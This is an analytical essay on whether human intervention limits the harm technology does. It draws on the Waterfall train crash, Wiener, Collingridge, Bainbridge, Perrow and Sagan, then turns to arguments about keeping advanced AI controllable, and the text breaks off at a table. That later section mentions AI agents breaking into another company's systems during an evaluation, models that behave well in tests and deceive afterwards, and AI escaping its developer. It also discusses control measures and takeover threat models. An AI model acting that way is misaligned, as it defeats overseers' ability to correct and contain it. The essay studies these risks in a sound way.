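# Human intervention as a limit on the harms of technology, and whether it holds for advanced AI

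## What it takes to stop or correct a technology in time

Human intervention in a technology means stopping, overriding, correcting, withdrawing or containing it while it is in use. Societies have tolerated many dangerous machines partly because someone was close enough to shut them off, and partly because someone had to answer for the damage. People disagree about how much this arrangement limited harm and whether it can do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems will break it.

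A dead man's switch is a control that stops a machine when its operator lets go. On a train it is usually a pedal or handle that the driver has to keep pressed. If the driver faints and releases it, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. For this to work, the designers must know in advance which fault to guard against, in this case a driver who can no longer drive. The train must also have a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave a system without further harm, and the danger must end when the machine stops.

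A lathe is safe once it is switched off, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. Machines between these extremes take more care to stop safely. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, manufacturers must build lifting gear so that a load cannot fall freely when the power fails, and a part that has stopped must not drift into a dangerous position. Most machinery must also have an emergency stop. The exceptions include machines on which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not let anyone take the special measures that the danger calls for. Even where the regulation requires an emergency stop, it is a backup to guards and other safeguards and cannot replace them.

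The first of the three conditions, that the designers have correctly foreseen the fault, was not met in the train accident near Waterfall station in New South Wales, Australia, on 31 January 2003. A four-car train carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, with the train at full power.

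The train had a dead man's pedal, which passed its tests after the crash. It triggered the brakes if the driver pressed too lightly or too hard, but an unconscious man's legs can supply the right pressure. An instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had reported in November 1988 that the weight of his own legs would hold the pedal in place. In 1991 the manufacturer conceded that this was possible in theory for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The driver in 2003 weighed about 118 kg. Investigators tested police volunteers of his height and weight in a simulator, and they held the pedal down without trying to. Measurements on several trains help explain this, because setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force but keeping it set took only about 39 to 54.

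Stopping was the right remedy at Waterfall, but it is only one kind of intervention. A pilot *overrides* a faulty autopilot by taking back the controls, since the aircraft has to keep flying. *Correcting* means changing a faulty setting or undoing a wrong decision while the system stays in service. *Containing* means limiting how far a fault's effects spread without fixing the fault, as when a ship's crew shuts the fire doors.

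*Withdrawing* a product means taking it off the market or out of use. The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as bringing back or disabling a system that organisations already have. A withdrawal in this sense leaves every delivered copy running. The Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 14* page, lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the power to halt the system in a safe state. A supervisor can easily have one power without the other. For example, a bank clerk may be able to overturn a loan refusal but not to switch off the software that scores applicants.

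### The chain behind an intervention

For any intervention to succeed, five things have to go right in sequence. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the authority to deal with it, and act. Then the action has to work.

The Waterfall train had a second safeguard, the guard, who rode at the other end with an emergency brake in his compartment. The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators examined the steps he would have had to take to intervene, and almost none was reliable. It was hard for him to notice anything wrong because the train had already run fast for a quarter of an hour before Waterfall, and many drivers exceeded the limit on the straight before the curve. He was also probably very tired. He would have found it just as hard to understand what was happening, because nobody had trained him to recognise a train that was out of control.

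The guard had the formal authority to intervene. His training workbook made him responsible for the passengers' safety and told him to be ready to stop the train at once. But junior guards described a large difference in status between drivers and guards, and drivers expected a call on the intercom or the bell before anyone touched the emergency brake, which takes up seconds. The guard said he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Even if he had acted earlier, the brakes would have had to slow the train to below about 110 km/h, the speed at which it would overturn on that curve.

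A chain of this kind is less reliable than any of its links. Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

so the intervention fails in about 23% of the cases that call for it. Engineers call this figure the *probability of failure on demand*: the chance that a safeguard, which may be a device or a person, fails when someone needs it. Dividing 1 by it gives the factor by which the safeguard cuts the risk, here about 4.4.

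*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for chemical and oil plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, covers alarms that depend on an operator's response. An alarm with a probability of 0.1 or more of failing when needed falls into the lower of two safety classes, and a plant may count on it to cut risk by a factor of ten at most. That probability includes failures of the sensor, the alarm, the operator, and the valve or switch the operator uses. In a chain of five links, each would have to work about 98% of the time to bring the overall failure probability down to 0.1, and about 99.8% of the time to bring it down to 0.01.

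Real failures tend to cluster rather than occur independently. Within a single chain, this helps slightly. If the guard who misses the warning would also have hesitated over the brake, both weaknesses spoil the same intervention instead of two different ones, and the chain could succeed as often as 95% of the time. With separate safeguards, clustering makes it more likely that all of them fail together. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, but as often as one time in ten if a single cause defeats them both. The State Rail Authority had unknowingly created this kind of dependence. Its medical procedures for drivers relied on the dead man's system always stopping the train, so the flaw in the pedal undermined the medical checks as well.

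### Response time and available time

An intervention can succeed at every step and still come too late. *Response time* runs from the start of a fault to the moment an intervention takes effect. *Available time* runs from the start of the fault to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm anymore. The response time has to be shorter than the available time.

Process engineers call the time available to prevent a hazardous event process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial plant users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A common rule of thumb is that a safeguard should respond in less than half that time. In a note, the British Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) questions the basis for this margin. It also measures the time from a later point, when the process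 trips the safeguard, because it may be impossible to establish when the original fault occurred.

That difficulty is practical. Nobody knows exactly when the Waterfall driver lost control. Investigators could only estimate that about 68 seconds passed between his last probable action, applying full power, and the signal where their timing ends.

Only some vigilance controls could have acted within the 68 seconds. A vigilance control requires drivers to signal at intervals that they are alert, and if they don't, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then brakes. The Waterfall train had no such device. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only vigilance controls that adjust to the driver's tasks and the train's speed could finish this cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the official inquiry concluded that the type on the operator's intercity trains would have prevented the accident.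 But the investigators cautioned that on other stretches of track, a train could reach overturning speed before even the shortest cycle finished.

American regulators handle the same problem with a formula. According to FindLaw's text of the federal rule on alerters, the American name for these devices, the number of seconds before the alarm is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That makes 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Below 20 mph, the interval stays at roughly two minutes. At higher speeds, the train always covers about two-thirds of a mile before the alarm sounds, and then needs further distance to brake. The formula in effect fixes a distance, which makes sense for a train because its hazards lie ahead on a known track.

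A train crash can be prevented only before a certain moment. The passengers on the Waterfall train were unhurt until it reached the curve, where nearly all the harm happened at once. Many other faults do damage from the first minute, and the total harm depends on how much has built up by the time someone stops them. The table compares three patterns of harm, using invented numbers.

| Stop takes effect after | Steady harm, 1 unit a minute | Harm that starts at 1 unit and doubles every 5 minutes | Harm complete at release, 100 units |
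|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 16 | 100 |
| 45 minutes | 45 | 512 | 100 |
| 50 minutes | 50 | 1,024 | 100 |

If a technology causes one unit of damage per minute, stopping it after 45 minutes leaves 45 units, and each further five minutes of delay adds five more. If the damage starts at one unit and doubles every five minutes, it reaches 512 units after 45 minutes, half of them from the last five minutes, and each further five minutes doubles the total again. When there is no time to intervene after release, as with a bullet that has left the barrel, people can only take precautions beforehand or repair the damage afterwards.

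Doubling harm is also easy to underestimate while it is small. After 20 minutes it stands at 16 units, against 20 for the steady fault, so a supervisor who could respond to only one alarm and judged by the damage so far would choose the wrong one. A faster response also reduces doubling harm far more than steady harm. Cutting the delay from 45 minutes to 22.5 halves the steady harm but reduces the doubling harm from 512 units to about 23. In a real fault, the doubling eventually slows as less is left to damage, and how soon that happens depends on how much the fault can reach.

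### Predictability, causal reach and reversibility

Three properties of a technology largely decide how strong the chain is and which pattern the harm follows.

*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, including in untested conditions. It helps people notice and understand trouble. The Waterfall guard detected trouble, though late, because he expected the train to brake at a certain spot and it did not. When a machine's ordinary behaviour varies a great deal, an observer has no such sign to watch for. Predictability also affects whether the action works, since engineers build stops for the faults they can foresee. The pedal was designed to respond if the driver's foot lifted or stamped, but not if a resting leg held it somewhere in between.

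*Causal reach* is how many people, places and other systems a technology's actions can affect before anyone can respond. It determines how fast harm grows and how long it can keep growing. It also makes the links of authority and action harder to maintain, because a stop has to take effect everywhere the fault has spread. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires stop controls on machines that work together to be able to halt all related equipment too, if its continued running could be dangerous. One manufacturer can arrange that for one production line, but when a fault crosses from one company's systems into another's, there may be no single person with the right or the means to stop all of them.

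*Reversibility* is how far people can undo a technology's effects after they have stopped it. It matters most when the harm is complete at release. A mistaken bank transfer is complete as soon as it goes through, but the bank can often recover the money, in which case a slow response does little harm. Nobody can undo a death or the publication of a secret. Reversibility also affects which kind of intervention makes sense. If errors are easy to undo, an operator can leave the system running and correct mistakes as they turn up.

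### What a bound on risk means

Human control "bounds" the risk of a technology if it puts a ceiling on the harm done before an intervention takes effect. This is different from making failure unlikely, but the usual definition of risk makes the two easy to confuse. In the AI Act, for instance, as the European Commission explains its terms, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A machine that fails once in a thousand years and does 10,000 units of harm averages 10 units a year, and so does a machine that fails once in five years and does 50. By that measure they are equally risky, but only the owner of the second can promise that no single failure will do more than 50 units of harm.

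Human intervention sets such a ceiling when we know the longest the response can take and how fast the harm grows in the meantime. If the response takes at most 45 minutes and the harm grows by one unit a minute, the ceiling is 45 units. But the ceiling holds only if the intervention happens. With the five-link chain above, the intervention fails in about 23% of cases, and the harm then continues until something else ends it.

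A machine's limited reach often limits the harm it can do, even when nobody intervenes. A lathe can injure only the people near it, whether or not anyone reaches the switch. In the Waterfall train accident, both the deadman pedal and the guard failed to stop the train, and the 49 people at greatest risk were those on board. Some of the safety that people credit to an operator's ability to intervene may have come from the machine's inability to do much harm beyond its immediate surroundings.

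## Theories of when human control limits harm

### Machines that outrun their supervisors

The Waterfall guard had a working brake but realized too late that he needed it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), expected this to happen more often as machines became faster. In his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued against the popular belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it.

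Wiener warned that a machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing, even if they may eventually understand any machine they can build. Their criticism then comes too late to matter. A faster machine leaves its supervisors less time to work out what it is doing, but they still need about as long as before. He argued that people can keep control only if their understanding develops in step with the machine's performance.

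Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and it adjusted the weights to fit the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought this kind of programming left designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps behind a machine's conclusions.

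An off switch limits harm only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of his body's position. He also imagined a factory owner who produces bottles at maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner fails because he learns about sales too late, not because the factory runs too fast for him to follow. The argument therefore also covers slow machines whose bad effects take a long time to show.

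Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. They would then have to exercise all their control before release, and his example of a machine trained on war games gives a reason to doubt that they would manage it. The machine could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

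Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

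Samuel could be right about this without weakening Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will either, and it does exactly what its owner ordered. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their own instructions, as the programmer who lost at checkers had found. Samuel's argument about blame was stronger, since if every intention in a machine comes from a person, a person should answer for it. He held this view for decades. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He conceded that computers had taken over work, such as information processing, that Wiener in 1952 had thought beyond them.

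A more damaging objection to Wiener is that people can stop a machine without understanding it. The factory owner could have set production to halt at 10,000 unsold bottles, just as a fuse cuts off an excessive current whatever the cause. But somebody has to know in advance which quantity to limit. Wiener's argument is therefore weak for machines whose dangerous outputs people can name beforehand, and much stronger for machines that learn strategies nobody considered.

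### Technologies that become harder to change

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a similar race between knowledge and events, over decades. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the harm and can change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but "the need for it cannot be foreseen", in the wording quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time people know about the harm, change has become slow and expensive.

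Collingridge used the car as an example. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that designers could easily have altered it in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time the damage was clear, decades later, the car had become difficult to change. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. Other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

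Entrenchment can also hide mistakes. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners build more supply than they expect to need, in case demand is higher. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the high forecast appears to have been right.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that stay easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. A decision is "corrigible" in his sense (AI researchers use the word differently) if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can soon be repaired. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised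 infrastructure as warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Flexibility of this kind usually costs more at the start. Suppose a power company expects to need 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can build one large plant for $1 billion or a hundred 10-megawatt units for $1.2 billion, spreading the work evenly over the ten years in either case. After four years it learns that demand will stop at 400 megawatts. With the small units, it can stop building, having spent $480 million. The large plant would have cost $400 million by then and produced nothing, so the company's cheapest option would be to abandon it and buy forty small units, for a total of $880 million. The small units therefore save $400 million if the forecast is wrong in this way and cost an extra $200 million if it is right.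 They are cheaper on average only if the chance of this error is above one in three.

Croy's main objection is that if early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, developers cannot estimate how likely or severe their mistakes will be, and so cannot tell how much flexibility is worth building in. Croy thinks ignorance is rarely that complete. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He wants developers to include some easily corrected technologies among those they pursue, but does not require every technology to be easy to correct.

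Genus and Stirling point to a part of Collingridge's work that softens this objection. People may be able to avoid the biggest mistakes without foreseeing a technology's particular harms, because they can learn from earlier decisions of the same kind. A planner who knows how large irrigation schemes turned out has some idea of what it would cost to correct a mistake in another rigid, expensive project. But this does not establish how likely such a mistake is.

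Later experience counts against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then made manufacturers clean them up. They could do so because a new technology often does harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine, for example, may still emit combustion gases that chemists understand well.

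According to the same article, these successes depend on nature being able to withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It also identifies harder cases, including newly discovered mechanisms of harm and technologies with diffuse, expanding and poorly defined capabilities. The dilemma therefore hinders control most where effects are hard to predict and reverse, and where their range keeps growing.

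### What automation leaves to the operator

Operators in a control room may have minutes or seconds to correct a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when engineers automate an industrial process and leave a person to deal with whatever goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

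Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can adjust a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring the system, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator is also likely to take over when something is wrong and the process needs more skill than usual.

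Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. They build it up by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Even an expert needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once when an alarm sounds must act on minimal information, and cannot make well-informed decisions until he has had time to check and think.

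Vigilance experiments have shown that people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the deviation is beyond control.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules if it decides faster than they can, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the operator has no good basis for that judgement, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Designers could slow the computer down and make it use methods that people can follow, but it would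 lose some efficiency.

Her advice on failures depends mainly on how much time they leave.

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening | Manual shutdown is usable |
| The failure leaves too little time for diagnosis but enough for rehearsed actions | Practise those actions often on a realistic simulator, and automate any that do not fit into the time |
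| The failure takes seconds and comes without warning | Install a reliable automatic response at whatever cost. If that is impossible and the costs of failure are unacceptable, do not build the process |

The rule for failures within seconds applies however talented or alert the operators are. Without any earlier sign of trouble, even someone who had followed the process closely would have no information to act on. Bainbridge's example of such a process was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Designers who follow the rule still have to foresee the fast failures, as the makers of the Waterfall pedal had to foresee how a driver might collapse. Operator training has the same limit. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so trainers can at best teach general strategies for solving problems.

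Bainbridge drew on psychological studies and examples from industry, and did not count how often takeovers fail. Some of her material supports the opposite view. In one experiment she cites, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot than without, although manual control was better for a single simple task. She also noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Her argument about skill would fail if operators who rarely intervene took over as well as those who do it daily. If she is right, the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of taking over.

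### Accidents that nobody can diagnose in time

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents in which several small faults combine in a way nobody had expected. Operators have less hope of finding the cause of these accidents than of finding the faults Bainbridge described. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

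Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In a system with high *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, parts mostly interact in the expected order. In a system with *tight coupling*, there is little slack between the parts, so trouble in one quickly reaches the next. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow considered nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled, and he expected the worst accidents in such systems.

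He illustrated the idea with someone who misses a job interview. The glass coffee pot has cracked, breakfast takes too long, and in the rush the applicant leaves the car and house keys locked inside. A friend has the spare key. The neighbour's car will not start, a labour dispute has halted the buses, and the extra demand has left no taxis free. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* notes that each failure was trivial and had a backup. The same dispute made both the bus and the taxi unavailable, though they had looked like independent backups.

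Operators in a plant cannot see most of these connections. They have indirect and sometimes contradictory readings, and they tend to settle on a familiar explanation that fits. In a loosely coupled system, a wrong guess does little harm because there is time for another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* that events in a tightly coupled system escalate before operators can understand them and respond correctly. Before operators understand what is happening, their actions may make things worse, even if each one is sensible on the evidence they have. *High-reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

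Perrow thought better management could not fully solve this. In a complex system, the people closest to a fault need freedom to investigate and improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs immediate, rehearsed responses under central control. He doubted that one organisation could provide both. Adding safeguards may not help either, because each new device is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Bainbridge similarly advised against building a process whose fast failures nobody can control.

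Perrow's theory is hard to refute because by "normal" he meant inevitable, not frequent, so forty safe years at a plant are compatible with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* nevertheless treats the records of civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, and attributes them largely to layers of redundant safeguards and to competent organisations that run the equipment and learn from experience.

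Fukushima in 2011 is an awkward case for both sides. Several things went wrong at once and the reactors failed, much as Perrow would have expected. Yet the article estimates approximately zero deaths from public radiation exposure, because the authorities evacuated the surrounding communities. The evacuation itself led to about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. People could still prevent much of the harm after it was too late to save the reactors, because evacuating residents did not depend on diagnosing the fault.

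### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's test

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, which seemed to contradict Perrow. They asked how these organisations did dangerous work with so few serious accidents, and found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as equipment, and constant training. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever was best placed to act. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations and was expected to do so if he saw danger, whereas the guard at Waterfall had similar authority only on paper.

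This answers Perrow's argument about management more directly than his argument about complexity. An aircraft carrier shows that an organisation can combine strict discipline with local freedom to intervene. Air traffic control is weaker evidence because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct an error, so its safety may owe a good deal to loose coupling. According to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, writers on health care cite high-reliability theory, the more optimistic of the two, more often than Perrow's.

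In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other on the safety of American nuclear weapons. The book opens by presenting them as opposing accounts of accidents and organisational learning (Purcell 1999, a review with the same title). The case favoured high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and many backup systems, and everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident. No accidental nuclear war had occurred, so Sagan looked for near-accidents. If high-reliability theory was right, there should have been few, and the organisations should have learned from them.

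Sagan, in *The limits of safety*, found many close calls with nuclear weapons, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that made pilots and radar operators believe the United States was under nuclear attack. In one case, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. Once the base learned of the mistake, an officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

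*Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) retells Sagan's account of another case, in which nothing malfunctioned. An Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The base went ahead with the test during the crisis, while other missiles there carried nuclear warheads. Each decision followed its own routine, but together they could have looked to Soviet observers like the start of an attack.

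Sagan largely sided with Perrow. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the research, he argued that adding safety devices to a complex organisation often produces hidden failures with a common cause, and that tight coupling then spreads them. He also argued that organisations struggle to learn because their members have their own interests to protect. This weakens an important part of the high-reliability argument, because an organisation that conceals its near-accidents cannot learn much from them.

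A defender of high reliability theory could answer that every one of these incidents ended without catastrophe, so some layer of protection must have held. Sagan credited individuals' common sense more than the system. At Volk Field a person intervened successfully, but he improvised, and nobody could have estimated his chance of success beforehand. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many such incidents occurred and how people caught each one, but Sagan found that political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what anyone could learn about them.

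## Arguments about whether advanced AI can be kept correctable

The officer at Volk Field could stop the fighters because they were still on the ground. People who doubt that anyone could do the same with advanced AI usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. People limited the harm from earlier technologies because they could foresee faults, stop machines and correct them.
2. They could do this because the machines behaved predictably and had limited causal reach.
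3. Advanced AI systems are less predictable than those machines and have greater causal reach.
4. Human intervention may therefore fail to limit the harm that advanced AI systems do.

The first premise may overstate the role of human intervention, because technology's limited reach also kept harm down, as it did at Waterfall. The argument still holds with this correction, because a system with greater reach loses that protection too.

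The second premise is too strong, because people can sometimes control what they cannot predict, as the fuse and the Fukushima evacuation show. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements: the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances to the plan, and compatible goals among the different parts. Reaction time and reach both count towards capacity, and prediction is not a requirement. A supervisor who cannot predict a system may therefore make up for it with a fast and wide response, so the main danger is a system that people can neither predict nor respond to in time.

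For the third premise, some of the best evidence on predictability comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject the conclusion. The paper describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on information that would come too late to be useful in practice. The paper also mentions an early Bing chatbot that went wrong in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

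Causal reach depends less on the AI model than on what people connect it to. A program that suggests a bank transfer has less reach than the same program with the bank's passwords. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even limited systems can be hard to control if organisations deploy them widely enough or link them to important decisions. If many institutions rely on the same model, they may all fail at once, like the bus and the taxi in Perrow's story. The third premise is therefore partly a prediction about how much access people will give AI systems.

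Even if all three premises hold, it only follows that intervention *may* fail. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between capability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time t and the second for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand rather than something anyone can calculate. It does help to separate two claims that are easy to confuse. A growing gap is compatible with safety if people started with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

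### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but predicts that people will stay in control by limiting the power they hand over. It separates inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argues that adoption takes decades. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 systems for making decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most used decades-old statistical techniques. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan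 on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, still expected the main effects to take decades.

Slow adoption would leave time to build controls. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the approver would either stop checking properly or lose out to a competitor who skips the step. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, agrees that intervention should be an exception, and suggests replacing or reconfiguring a system that needs constant correction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset limit, and restricting a system's access to what its task requires. They also want actions to be reversible by design. For the few tasks that need superhuman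 speed, they recommend narrow automatic tools under overall human control, much as Bainbridge did for failures that take seconds.

They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with something important. Early failures expose clumsy systems, but are less likely to expose one that behaves properly during tests and badly afterwards. The authors consider such deception an engineering problem, and say developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

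The essay does not cover military AI. It concedes that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, and that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from forecasters who expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They argue that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, rather than the average hospital. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and say the doctors mostly did so without their institutions' involvement. Doctors can still reject a chatbot's advice, so the figure does not show that they have handed over their decisions. The forecasters' argument is stronger for AI companies, which have the skill to use new models immediately and face little regulation. Slow adoption elsewhere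 gives no protection from a system that does harm inside the company that built it, or escapes from there.

Events in 2026 supported part of this objection. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. That supports their claim that such methods exist, but it weakens their earlier expectation that companies would have good enough reasons to use them.

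### Whether control can last

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable, but mainly while AI is close to human level. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that defenders know which programs to trust. Intelligence agencies cannot assume either, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal. The project thinks that developers of very capable AI will similarly need systems that do not want to defeat the controls.

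In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He divides methods of control into those that limit what a system can do, such as restricted environments, tripwires and off switches, and those that shape what it is motivated to do. He considers the first kind temporary at best. He also says nobody has proved the problem solvable even in principle, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

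This is a demanding standard. Nobody has proved that aircraft are completely safe either, but people fly because the risk is low and a crash affects a limited number of people. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety means nothing when the possible harm is human extinction. That answer depends on the system he chose to analyse, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chose this worst case because anyone who could control it could also control easier ones. But failing to control it would not show that people must lose control of a weaker system, and he accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He predicts, but does not prove, that progress will eventually force people to face the worst case.

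Always being able to switch off an AI system might not be enough to keep people in control. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people lose control when they can no longer get what they set out to get, whether or not an AI system has gained anything. If faulty ordering software left a city's shops without food, the residents would have lost control in this sense even if an engineer could turn off the software at any moment. Chin and colleagues conclude that this kind of loss does not require superintelligence and has been possible for a long time. The definition also covers many ordinary failures of government and business, so evidence of such a loss is not evidence of an AI takeover.

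Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route, in which people delegate more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. Delegation does not lead to this if people keep both the right to decide and a way to replace the system. The danger resembles Collingridge's entrenchment. For example, a hospital may still have the legal right to switch off its scheduling system after the last employee who could do the scheduling by hand has retired.

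### What evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is about facts that people can investigate.

| Question | Answer that favours continued control | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
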